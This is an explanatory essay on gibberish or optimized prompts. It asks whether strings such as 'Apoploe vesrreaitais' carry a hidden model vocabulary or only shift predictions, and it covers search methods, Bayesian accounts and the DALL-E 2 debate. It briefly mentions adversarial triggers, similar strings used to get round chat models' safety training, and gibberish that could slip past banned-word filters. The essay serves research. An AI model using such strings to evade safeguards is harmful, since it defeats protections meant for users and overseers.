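# Gibberish prompts: messages in a model's own language, or conditions that shift its predictions?

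## What gibberish prompts are and the two readings of them

A gibberish prompt is a string that people cannot read but that reliably produces a particular response from a language or image model. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples, each next to the ordinary request it stands in for. For the request "Describe the star formation process.", an automatic search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". The chat model Vicuna responds similarly to both strings.

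Researchers disagree about why this works. The string may encode the request in an internal vocabulary that the model decodes. Or it may carry no message and only make text about star formation more likely, as any context makes some continuations more likely than others. An intermediate view is that the string is damaged English and the model relies on the words that are still recognizable.

Papers refer to gibberish prompts as autoprompts, pseudoprompts, evil twins or unnatural languages, and these terms mean roughly the same thing. Most gibberish prompts are optimized prompts, which an automatic search found for a stated goal. Not all optimized prompts are gibberish, since a search can also return readable text.

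### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary in the star-formation example has 32,000 tokens, including pieces of other alphabets, so a search over tokens can easily put Cyrillic in the middle of an English-looking string. For any stretch of text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) uses the example "Thanks for all the", after which a model gives some probability to "fish" and some to every other word in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

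The same numbers give the probability of a whole reply. Suppose that after some prompt the model gives "Stars" a probability of 0.2 as the next token, and that after the prompt plus "Stars" it gives "form" a probability of 0.5. The probability of "Stars form", given the prompt, is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In general, for a prompt $p$ and a reply $d$ consisting of tokens $d_1, \dots, d_n$,

$$P(d \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid p, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1}).$$

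A new prompt changes these probabilities and leaves the model's learned parameters as they were.

Perplexity uses the same calculation to measure how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the inverse of the geometric average probability per token. "Stars form" has a perplexity of about 3.2 in the example, as if the model were choosing evenly among about three tokens at each step. A gibberish prompt typically has a very high perplexity, while the reply it produces has a low perplexity given the prompt. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to define a pseudoprompt as a string that the model gives a probability near zero, but that makes the wanted answer at least as probable as the real question does.

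Some models in this literature are base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others, such as Vicuna, were trained further to act as assistants. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, ran their searches on 17 open models, including some of each kind. The difference matters because an assistant may have learned to handle sloppy and misspelt requests, and a gibberish prompt could be another such request. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, repeated part of their work on base models for this reason.

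### Measuring how alike two prompts are

To claim that two prompts do the same job, one needs a measure of how far apart their effects are. The usual choice is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Take a toy case with only two possible replies, one about stars and one about something else. After the readable request, the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After gibberish string A the figures are 0.8 and 0.2, and after string B they are 0.5 and 0.5. KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each reply, and averages these logarithms according to how often the readable request would produce each reply:

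- String A: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04
- String B: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

String A is a much better substitute for the readable request than string B. The measure is not symmetric. If the weights come from string B instead, the divergence between B and the readable request is 0.51.

A real model has too many possible replies to list, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the divergence from a sample. They had the model write 100 replies to the original prompt, and averaged the gap between each reply's log-probability under the original and under the substitute. The star-formation string scored 4.4, against 16.3 for "What leads to the creation of new stars?", a question that GPT-4 proposed after seeing the replies. Each gap is the total over all the tokens of a reply. With natural logarithms, 4.4 means that a typical reply to the original prompt is about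 80 times less probable after the gibberish. The measure also compares exact texts, so a paraphrase can score badly even if it leads the model to give an equally good explanation in different words.

### How a search finds such a string

In outline, the search starts from a string, tries swapping single tokens, keeps a swap that makes the wanted output more likely, and repeats the process. For the star-formation pair, the wanted output was the set of sampled replies. Making those replies more likely is equivalent to lowering the estimated KL divergence, because the part of the estimate that depends on the original prompt stays fixed.

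The search can start from an arbitrary string or from a readable guess at the prompt. Melamed and colleagues tried both and got closer matches when they started from GPT-4's guess. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from the finished string, since an English word in it may be left over from the guess only because removing it didn't improve the match.

The technique goes back to attacks on text classifiers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that push a model to a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to find out what a model has already learned. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally"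 after each review, the language model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for the hand-written "this movie was". Others have since used similar strings to get round the safety training of chat models.

The AutoPrompt result is odd if you think of a language model as a summary of the text it learned from. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) calls it paradoxical that a model trained to reproduce the statistics of natural language responds better to input completely outside those statistics.

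### Three readings

The **message reading** resolves the paradox by assuming that the string is gibberish only to humans. It has content in a vocabulary or code internal to the model, and the model decodes it. Duan and colleagues come close to this view when they say their strings "maintain semantic meanings for LLMs". In keeping with that description, they count a string as equivalent to a sentence if a model reproduces the sentence when asked to turn the string back into natural language. Researchers have made a similar claim about DALL-E 2, an image generator.

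On the **conditioning reading**, the string has no hidden message to decode and only changes the probabilities of what comes next. An argument for this reading comes from Nando Tezoh and colleagues, who attribute the unreadability to the search, which scores a string only by the answer it leads to and not by how natural it is. Their argument addresses how the strings arise, not what the model does with them. But it removes one reason for positing a hidden vocabulary, since the search would produce gibberish whether or not such a vocabulary existed.

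The **degraded-text reading** treats the string as damaged natural language in which some keywords survive, and the model picks them out and pieces them together. The star-formation string fits this reading well. It contains "of stars" intact, "Produ" is the start of "production", and "efect" is one letter short of "effect". A person who saw only the string could guess that it has something to do with the production of stars. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) argue along these lines in *Evil twins are not that evil* that gibberish prompts are less opaque than they look. Duan and colleagues use the vocabulary of the message reading for their headline claim about unnatural languages, but they explain the mechanism in much the same way as the degraded-text reading does, with the model filtering out noise, extracting keywords and inferring how they fit together.

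### Two kinds of meaning

The word "means" is ambiguous, and the most useful distinction here comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His *Meaning* (1957) separates natural meaning from the meaning that utterances have. Smoke naturally means fire because the two are causally related, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*. Grice's own example is spots that mean measles. He pointed out that nobody can say the spots meant measles and then add that the patient did not have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus are an utterance meaning that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor has made a mistake.

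On Grice's account, an utterance, unlike smoke, has a certain kind of intention behind it. Someone means something by an utterance if they intend it to affect an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. Drawing a man a picture of his wife with another man qualifies, because he learns something from the drawing only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him. Showing him a photograph of the same scene does not, because he would learn the same thing if he found the photograph by accident.

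Grice also rejected a theory that would have made the message reading very easy to establish. According to that theory, a sign has meaning if, through conditioning, it tends to produce a certain attitude in an audience and that attitude tends to produce the sign in speakers. ("Conditioning" here means forming habits, not conditioning a probability on a context.) His counterexample was a man putting on a tail coat. People who think they are going to a dance tend to put one on, and onlookers tend to conclude that they are going to a dance, but putting on the coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" in the way a sentence does. He also imagined a person who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt as a request to blush. Grice thought the grunt has no such meaning either, because recognising the intention has to give the audience a reason for its response, and here it only causes the response.

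A reliable effect is therefore not enough for meaning, and a low KL divergence shows only a reliable effect. Applied strictly, Grice's account would settle the dispute against the message reading. Nobody uttered "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" to tell a model something by having it recognise their intention; a search kept the string because it improved the score. But that verdict depends on the string's history and would hold whatever happened inside the model, so it cannot be what researchers are arguing about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival theories, one of which looks to the function that expressions serve. That approach gives the message reading more support, since a search does select strings for what they do. It may give too much, because a locksmith also cuts a key for what it does, and a key has no content.

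The comparison with smoke is also imperfect, because smoke accompanies fire, whereas people writing about stars do not, as far as anyone knows, produce "bundculesтик". If the conditioning reading is right, the string is more like steam that sets off a smoke alarm. The alarm responds as it would to smoke, but the steam does not mean fire in either of Grice's senses.

### What each reading predicts

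The conditioning reading is trivially true if it says only that a gibberish prompt changes the probabilities of a model's next tokens, since every prompt works that way, including "Describe the star formation process." when given to Vicuna. The message reading is also trivial if a string's content is defined as whatever the string makes a model write. The two sides can usefully disagree about how the effect comes about, and in particular whether it depends on content that is stable and recombinable. Content is stable if a part of the string makes the same contribution wherever it occurs, and recombinable if parts can be rearranged with predictable results. Readable prompts pass this test easily. If "volcano" replaces "star" in the original request, a competent model describes how volcanoes form. Whether gibberish passes also matters for simulator theory, the view that a language model imitates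 the processes that produce text.

The two readings differ on five points an experimenter can check. In the table, "transfer" means that a prompt found on one model also works on another.

| Test | Message reading | Conditioning reading | Degraded-text reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombining parts | A piece of one string adds the same content to another string, even if people cannot read the piece | Pieces lose their effect elsewhere, or have a different one | Readable pieces carry over and unreadable ones add little |
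| Word order | If the code has a grammar, a new order gives a different but coherent request | Order may matter a lot or hardly at all, and the changes follow no system | Keywords tolerate reordering, because the model supplies a plausible order; broken-up words do not |
| Synonyms | Tokens with the same internal content can replace each other, whether or not people see the likeness | A synonym does no better than an unrelated token | Synonyms work for keywords, and almost anything works for the rest |
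| Transfer | Poor, unless separate models have arrived at the same code | Patchy, and best between models with similar training | Good on any model that reads the language well |
| New questions | The model can answer questions about the content that played no part in the search | Answers fail, except where the general topic gives them away | Answers succeed when keywords suffice and fail when they depend on what the damage removed |

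Recombining pieces of gibberish strings comes closest to testing the question, though the obvious experiment does not separate all three readings. Suppose someone replaces "stars" with "volcanoes" in the gibberish string and gets a description of volcanoes. The message reading predicts that, but so does the degraded-text reading, because "stars" was already an English word. A piece like "bundcules" would be a better test. If it made the same recognisable contribution to many different strings, damaged English could hardly explain it, and the message reading would have real support.

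Transfer between models does not prove that the strings mean something. Good transfer fits the degraded-text reading best. A code private to one model should not carry over to another, so the message reading can explain transfer only by adding that different models have learned the same private vocabulary. A quirk of one network should not carry over either, but models that learned from much the same text may share quirks, so the conditioning reading is also compatible with a fair amount of transfer.

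Testing a gibberish prompt with new questions can mislead, because a string that makes astronomical text more likely will also make correct answers to astronomical questions more likely, even if it carries no message. A fair test needs answers that a model could not get from the topic or from general knowledge, such as a quantity or a fact about something invented. Duan and colleagues included test passages about nonexistent entities, generated by GPT-3.5, to rule out answers from general knowledge.

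The conditioning reading makes the fewest predictions, mostly that patterns will be absent, so it is the natural null hypothesis. A pattern found in a well-controlled experiment is evidence against it. Failing to find one is only weak evidence for it, because there could be a code that the experimenter did not know how to look for. Different readings may also fit different strings, or even different tokens in the same string. "Stars" could still work as an English word while "bundcules", in the same string, only shifts the probabilities.

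## Why a search for effective prompts returns gibberish

Searches return gibberish partly because there are so many possible strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows $32{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{45}$, strings of ten tokens. If only one in $10^{30}$ of these makes a model give a particular reply, about $10^{15}$ strings work, and almost none of them are sentences.

### How rare sentences are

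Picking a token at random from 32,000 takes about 15 bits, since $2^{15}$ is close to 32,000. Tokens in real English are more predictable. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured that predictability with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, using texts that averaged four to five characters per token. If each character carries two bits, which is probably generous, a token of readable text carries about 10 bits, or 5 fewer than a random one. Over ten tokens the difference is 50 bits, so roughly one string in $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$, is readable. Most readable strings are unrelated to any given request. Even if a request had a million ten-token paraphrases, they would make up only one in a billion of the strings that work.

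The rate of one in $10^{30}$ is an illustration, and the true rate must depend on how difficult the string's task is. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often random strings work for a very easy task. The model saw one worked example of a classification task, a new text and a short string, then had to supply the label. On a news-classification task, strings of random tokens beat the human-written "Answer:" between 21% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. With Llama 2, "obligedтиеCirc song" led to the right label for 92.2% of the examples used to select it, the same percentage as "The new text is the following:". But the worked example had already shown the model what to do. Strings that produce a particular explanation of star formation without an example must be far rarer, and there may be some replies that no ten-token string can produce.

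The counting argument also depends on a search being a random draw from the strings that work. Real searches change one token at a time and tend to stop at a good string near their starting point. The starting point therefore matters as well as the count, because a search that starts from a random string will almost certainly end in gibberish, while one that starts from a readable question might not.

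### The missing prior

A search could still favour the few working strings that are sentences, but the usual objective ignores how natural a string is. The search looks only for the prompt $q$ that maximizes $P(a \mid q)$ for a wanted answer $a$. Nando Tezoh and colleagues call this problem ill-posed. A best string always exists, because the number of strings is finite, but a great many others score about as well.

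Their remedy is to multiply by $P(q)$, the probability that the model gives to the prompt as a piece of text. In Bayesian terms this is a prior, and Bayes' rule shows what the product measures:

$$P(q \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid q)\,P(q)}{P(a)}$$

$P(a)$ is the same for every prompt, so the prompt with the highest product is also the most probable prompt given the answer. Searching for it means inferring the question from the answer, rather than finding whatever string makes the answer likely.

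Take two ten-token prompts:

- Prompt A is gibberish, with $P(a \mid A) = 0.9$ and $P(A) = 10^{-60}$. The product is $9 \times 10^{-61}$.
- Prompt B is an ordinary question, with $P(a \mid B) = 0.3$ and $P(B) = 10^{-15}$. The product is $3 \times 10^{-16}$.

A scores three times as high as B on the usual objective. With the prior included, B scores about $3 \times 10^{44}$ times as high as A. The prior has a much larger effect because $P(a \mid q)$ cannot exceed 1, so no prompt can improve on 0.3 by more than a factor of just over three, while the probabilities of prompts range over dozens of orders of magnitude.

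But a prior can also pull a search towards fluent prompts that do the job badly. A vague question that people often ask, with $P(q) = 10^{-12}$, would beat B even if the answer had a probability of only 0.001 given that question. When Melamed and colleagues penalized disfluent strings, they got readable prompts that were unlike the original request.

Image classifiers show the same pattern without any tokens. Adjusting an image's pixels to maximize a classifier's score for a class, with no prior over images, produces what *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) describes as "adversarial or fooling images". Researchers responded by adding priors, at first very simple ones that pulled pixel values towards zero. Unreadable results are therefore a common outcome of searching a very large space for a high score, and they need no explanation specific to language.

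### What a prior changed in practice

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested their remedy on 371 trivia questions with known answers. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, after training it further on similar questions, and they compared several ways of recovering a question from its answer:

- **GCG** (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. They ran it with and without the prior.
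- **PEZ** adjusts the model's input vectors directly and keeps moving them to the nearest real tokens.
- **Sampling** is their own method. It proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token, and usually accepts a change that raises $P(a \mid q)P(q)$. It sometimes accepts a change that lowers the product, with a probability that depends on how much is lost. Over a long enough run, it visits each prompt in proportion to $P(q \mid a)$.

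GCG and PEZ started either from ten random tokens or from a readable question. The readable questions came from a second copy of the model, which the researchers had trained on reversed text to write a question given an answer. Sampling always started from one of these questions.

| Method | Start | Probability of the answer, against the real question | Fluency, against the real question |
|---|---|---|---|
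| GCG | Random | Much higher | Far lower |
| GCG | Readable | Much higher | Improved, still far lower |
| GCG with prior | Random | About the same | Far lower, with almost no overlap |
| GCG with prior | Readable | Lower | Substantial overlap |
| PEZ | Random | About the same | Far lower |
| PEZ | Readable | About the same | Improved, still far lower |
| Sampling | Readable | Slightly lower | Closest of all |

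A language model acting as judge chose the sampled question as the most plausible for 329 of the 371 answers. That comparison favors sampling, because the other methods all started from random tokens. The fairest test of the prior compares GCG with and without it, both from a readable start. In that test, the prior made the prompts much more fluent, as the theory predicts. From a random start, GCG with the prior still produced gibberish such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for Roger Federer.

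Searches return gibberish partly because of the missing prior and partly because greedy searches get stuck. A sentence may score better than a gibberish string by dozens of orders of magnitude, but getting from one to the other takes many coordinated changes, and a greedy search needs each change to score well by itself. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) had the same difficulty in *ADAPT* when searching for inputs that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B. Whether GCG succeeded at all depended heavily on its starting string.

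Sampling can escape such traps, at least on easy tasks. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, combined the same kind of prior with a sampler and started from random strings. Given four English sentences with classical Chinese translations, the best of ten runs found a Chinese instruction that means "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." The model had only half a billion parameters. On a harder task, completing a line of poetry, a single run stayed near a wrong line until they added parallel runs that accepted bad changes more freely.

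The sampled trivia questions also show the drawback of a strong prior. In the data, the answer to "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion" is Sebastian Vettel. Sampling gave "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", and the model answered Lewis Hamilton. GCG can evidently make a target answer more probable without making it the model's actual answer. One GCG string for Roger Federer began with "lengULK", and the model answered "Lengulk".

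### Why an improbable string can still be informative

The arguments so far take it for granted that some gibberish works. One theory of why it might work treats prompting as inference. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that a hidden "concept" lies behind every training document and governs what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

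$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\, d(\text{concept})$$

Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". No ordinary document jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is very improbable text, yet GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. They proved that, in their idealized setting, predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept the examples share than the unnatural transitions between examples remove.

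A very improbable prompt can still be effective, because its effect depends on how much more probable it is under one concept than under another. Suppose a model has to decide whether a text is about astronomy or cookery, and the two are equally likely beforehand. A gibberish string might have a probability of $10^{-60}$ in an astronomy text and $10^{-63}$ in a cookery text. The string is extremely unlikely in either, but it shifts the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favor of astronomy. A fluent sentence that is equally probable in both would leave the odds even.

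To test what this kind of inference depends on, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose as prompts contained more and longer examples. It stayed flat when the training data had only one concept, and prompts built from concepts absent from the training data also failed.

The theorem covers prompts made of natural fragments with unnatural joins. It does not cover gibberish such as "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", where nearly every join is unnatural. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes more broadly that the result does not show that arbitrary natural-language prompts lead to Bayesian inference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested how language models revise their beliefs as evidence comes in and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule,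 which is evidence that real models depart from the ideal. The departures could be worse for gibberish, because training rewards a model for accurate probabilities on text like its training data and puts almost no pressure on how it compares probabilities as small as $10^{-60}$ and $10^{-63}$.

### The best prompt can be odd even for a perfect predictor

But strange prompts can arise even when inference is perfect. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied predictors of coin flips in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, a setting simple enough for a computer to try every possible prompt. In one case, the training sequences came from two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The task was to find a short sequence of flips that, used as a prompt, would make an ideal Bayesian predictor expect the 70% coin.

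The best prompt is all heads, although a sequence with 70% heads seems the natural choice. Each head is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely to come from the 70% coin as from the 20% coin, and each tail is only 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as likely. With ten flips, seven heads and three tails give odds of about 340 to 1 for the 70% coin. Ten heads give about 276,000 to 1, even though the 70% coin produces ten heads in a row less than 3% of the time. Anyone who did not know about the 20% coin would find the best prompt puzzling.

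Wenliang and colleagues also found that many prompts can be nearly as good as the best one. When they scored prompts on a limited sample of flips, the highest-scoring prompt often changed from sample to sample. Any practical search also has to use a limited sample, so it is risky to infer much from the particular tokens of an optimized prompt, since another sample might have produced different ones.

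The coin result is the strongest argument that odd prompts can be explained without a private language, because it shows that they can work best even on a flawless predictor. But ten heads are odd only in that they exaggerate the feature that distinguishes the right coin from the wrong one. The equivalent in English would be a list of astronomical keywords, which a person could easily interpret. The coin result therefore explains why a search returns prompts that no one would write, but it explains fragments like "bundcules" less well.

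### What no prompt can achieve

The inference view also implies limits on what a prompt can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) starts from the result that a network trained to predict sequences from many sources learns to approximate a Bayesian predictor over those sources. If the wanted behaviour matches a single source from training, a long enough string of tokens can bring it out almost perfectly. But it may be impossible to prompt for behaviour substantially unlike anything in training, or for a mixture of several sources.

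Genewein and colleagues demonstrated this limit with coin flips. They trained a network on sequences from coins with every possible bias, then tested it on a source that used a 20% coin half the time and an 80% coin the other half. After any prompt, an ideal predictor with this training has an estimate of the coin's bias with a single peak, so the estimate cannot be split between 20% and 80%. No prompt they tried reached the best possible performance on the mixture, although some methods of changing the network's weights did. A prompt, whether readable or gibberish, selects among behaviours that training has made available.

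With a simpler target, a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, short prompts allowed only coarse estimates. After $n$ flips, the ideal predictor estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/($n$ + 2). A six-flip prompt therefore gives 0.25 with one head and 0.125 with none, with no value in between, and after so few flips the estimate is still easy to shift. Genewein and colleagues tried every six-flip prompt on their trained networks and found that none was optimal, whereas a soft prompt of the same length, made of learned vectors that need not match any token, was optimal.

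Soft prompts also worked on an untrained Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. With random weights and a suitable soft prompt, it predicted coin flips almost as well as the ideal predictor, though its predictions got worse beyond the 50 flips used to find the prompt. An untrained network has learned no language, not even a private one, so an input can steer a network without containing anything the network has learned to decode. Prompts made of actual tokens did not achieve this on the untrained network, which suggests that gibberish prompts, which are made of tokens, do rely on something learned.

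### Which readings survive

The number of effective prompts and the search's lack of a prior explain the gibberish without a hidden vocabulary, but they do not rule one out. If a model had a hidden vocabulary with $10^{15}$ ways of asking about stars, a search with no prior would find those strings just as easily.

The inference view also allows for a code. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal Bayesian predictor that treats the start of its input as a program and makes the predictions that the program specifies. They call the construction very artificial, but its prompts would look like gibberish and still have definite content, which the predictor would decode by ordinary conditioning on its input. An ideal predictor cannot have a code with no source in its training data. Its response to "bundcules" must come from associations in the text it learned from, which for a language model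 includes misspellings, foreign words and computer code.

That favours the degraded-text reading, since a surviving keyword is the sort of evidence that distinguishes one subject from another. Some of the trivia prompts fit this reading. GCG found a string for Sebastian Vettel that ends in "driver", and the model gave the right answer. The word cannot be left over from a readable draft, because the search started from random tokens. Other strings fit badly. For the Triple Entente, the First World War alliance, GCG with the prior found "13 c Germany allied" followed by fragments of computer code. A person could guess the subject from that, but the model answered "13th".

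Gibberish prompts may also be conditions that shift the model's predictions, and this could happen in two ways that the Bayesian theory does not distinguish. Fragments like "bundcules" may shift the probabilities through faint associations that the model learned from real text. Or they may work through quirks of one network, in a region of inputs where training hardly constrained it and the theory makes no predictions. A private code that did not derive from the training text would have to come from the same region.

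## The hidden vocabulary of image models

The best-known claim that a model has its own vocabulary comes from Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*. They copied garbled text from images that DALL-E 2 had generated, used it as new prompts, and got recognizable subjects such as birds and vegetables. They ran no automatic search, so the missing prior that explains much other gibberish cannot explain theirs.

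DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, turns a prompt into a picture in stages. A text encoder from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, first converts the prompt's tokens into a vector, a long list of numbers. A generator then starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that matches the vector. Prompts with similar vectors lead to similar pictures. The generator draws letters as visual shapes, just as it draws leaves or feathers, and it often misspells words.

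### Writing copied out of pictures

Daras and Dimakis began with prompts likely to produce writing, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." The resulting picture contained the strings "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When they used these strings as prompts, "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetable dishes and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. They repeated the experiment with the farmers prompt and found "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced pictures of bugs. A picture of two whales talking about food contained "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", or something close to it, and that string produced pictures of seafood.

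They then tried the strings in longer prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced birds eating bugs in some images. The bird string also produced birds in several artistic styles, but it sometimes produced flying insects instead, so they described the common element as "something that flies".

Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that only about half the images for the bug string showed bugs or pests, and that most of the others showed different animals. Many transcribed strings gave random images, and finding a robust one took a lot of experimentation. They also conjectured that the strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning inputs that it encodes wrongly, so that the vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" happens to lie close to the vector for "bird". This would explain the results without a hidden vocabulary, but they could not test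 it because they could only send prompts to DALL-E 2 and look at the results.

The combined prompt is a weak test of the message reading, although one would expect a vocabulary to allow recombination. A picture of a bird eating a bug could appear even if the second string contributed nothing, because "eating" is English, birds commonly eat insects, and the bird string sometimes produced insects on its own. The paper does not report two simple controls that would have helped: replacing the bug string with random letters, and reversing the order to see whether the images then showed bugs eating birds.

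The translations were also flexible. The bird string came from a picture about vegetables, and Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers in it were talking about birds that interfere with their crops. But farmers might also talk about insects, weather or tractors, so many other results would have looked like a successful translation.

### Hilton's objections

Daras announced the finding on Twitter. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied that DALL-E had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, when Hilton added "3D render" to the bug string, DALL-E produced sea-related things instead of bugs, and when he added "cartoons", it produced grandmothers.

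Hilton also repeated the whale experiment. Felton (2022) reports in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* that the first few pictures contained no decipherable text. A later one contained "Evve waeles", which Hilton took to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". On this view, Daras "got lucky" when a string from the whale picture produced images of food.

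But Hilton conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds every time, "so there's for sure something to this". In Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*, Hilton's best guess is that this was random chance, or just possibly that the string looks like the Latin name of a bird or bug.

Daras answered that the vocabulary worked in easy prompts and sometimes in neutral ones, but not in hard ones. "Vicootes", for example, meant vegetables only in some contexts. Daras also argued that an adversarial attack does not have to work every time, and that unpredictable results in even one case in ten would be a serious security problem, for instance if gibberish got past a filter for banned words.

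The security argument is sound, but it holds whether or not the strings form a vocabulary. The reply considerably weakens the message reading it is meant to defend. Ordinary words also vary with context, and "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. But a cartoon of a bug still shows a bug, so a string that produces bugs in one prompt and grandmothers in a prompt for a cartoon does not have a stable meaning. Hilton's counterexamples were also hand-picked, so they refute the claim that the strings are generally consistent but don't show how often the strings fail.

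The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird string works but called its connection to the writing in the pictures spurious, because DALL-E 2 produces different "secret words" every time. His objection separates the claim that some gibberish strings reliably produce birds from the much stronger claim that the model writes in the same code that it reads. Testing the stronger claim would require checking whether strings copied from vegetable pictures produce vegetables more often than strings copied from other pictures. Even if they did, the degraded-text reading could explain the result, since "Vicootes" might be a bad spelling of "vegetables".

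### Fragments of real words

Hilton's remark about Latin names turned out to be useful. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) looked at how CLIP splits the bird string into tokens. CLIP uses byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of characters or fragments that often occur together. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare or invented words get split into several, so an invented word reaches the encoder as a new sequence of familiar pieces.

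"Apoploe" combines "apo" and "plo", which also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families (swifts and weavers). Millière suggested that these shared tokens explain at least part of the string's association with birds. This is plausible, and it would mean the string is a fragment of ordinary scientific vocabulary. But Millière did not test the suggestion. One test would be to change only those tokens and check whether the birds disappear.

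There is some independent evidence that tokens carry meaning in this way. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) cites a finding by Haslett and Cai that words sharing a token are more alike in meaning than words sharing an equally long run of letters. This holds even for pairs such as "purse" and "bursary", which share no meaningful part.

Millière instead built gibberish from pieces of real words. A "macaronic" prompt joins parts of words for the same thing in several languages. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines the Italian *uccelli*, the French *oiseaux*, the German *Vögel* and the Spanish *pájaros*, and DALL-E 2 responded with birds. The pieces did not have to follow CLIP's token boundaries, since "oisvogajaro" worked just as well. Some macaronic words also worked inside English sentences, such as "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" for a lizard eating a butterfly.

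An "evocative" prompt resembles a certain kind of word but contains no meaningful piece of any word. "Vacyloraxin" looks like the name of a medicine, and DALL-E 2 produced images of medicine. "Woldenbüchel" produced images of a German or Austrian village. Millière combined the two methods in "flyosus wingensis", which produced images of flying insects.

Millière tried many of the words on DALL-E mini as well, a separate model with a different design, different training data and a different way of splitting words into tokens. Some worked on both models:

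| Made-up word | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Birds | Houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | Lizards | Houses |
| Beaussoncour | A historic French town | Portraits in a 17th-century French style |

Millière thought the houses DALL-E mini produced for "voiscellpajaraux" might be French-looking architecture. If so, DALL-E mini responded to the overall look of the string, while DALL-E 2 responded to the bird words inside it. The same string would then have two different effects, both derived from real language. This would be hard to explain with a single hidden meaning, but would be expected if the effect depends on which associations a model has learned and how it splits the string.

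These are still case reports. Millière showed a few images per prompt and gave no success rates, although the sample images for the main list of macaronic words were not cherry-picked. The examples establish that fragments can make a subject appear in a picture, but not that fragments explain the strings Daras and Dimakis found.

An experiment with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights are public, suggests how fragments with different associations could produce one coherent picture. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) took pairs of nouns, averaged the encoder's vectors for each pair, and generated ten images from each average. When the average lay exactly midway, at least two of the ten images showed both concepts in 62% of cases. For example, "armour" and "spider" produced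 armored spiders. An invented word need not land midway between two real ones, but the experiment shows that the generator often turns an in-between vector into a sensible picture.

### Default images

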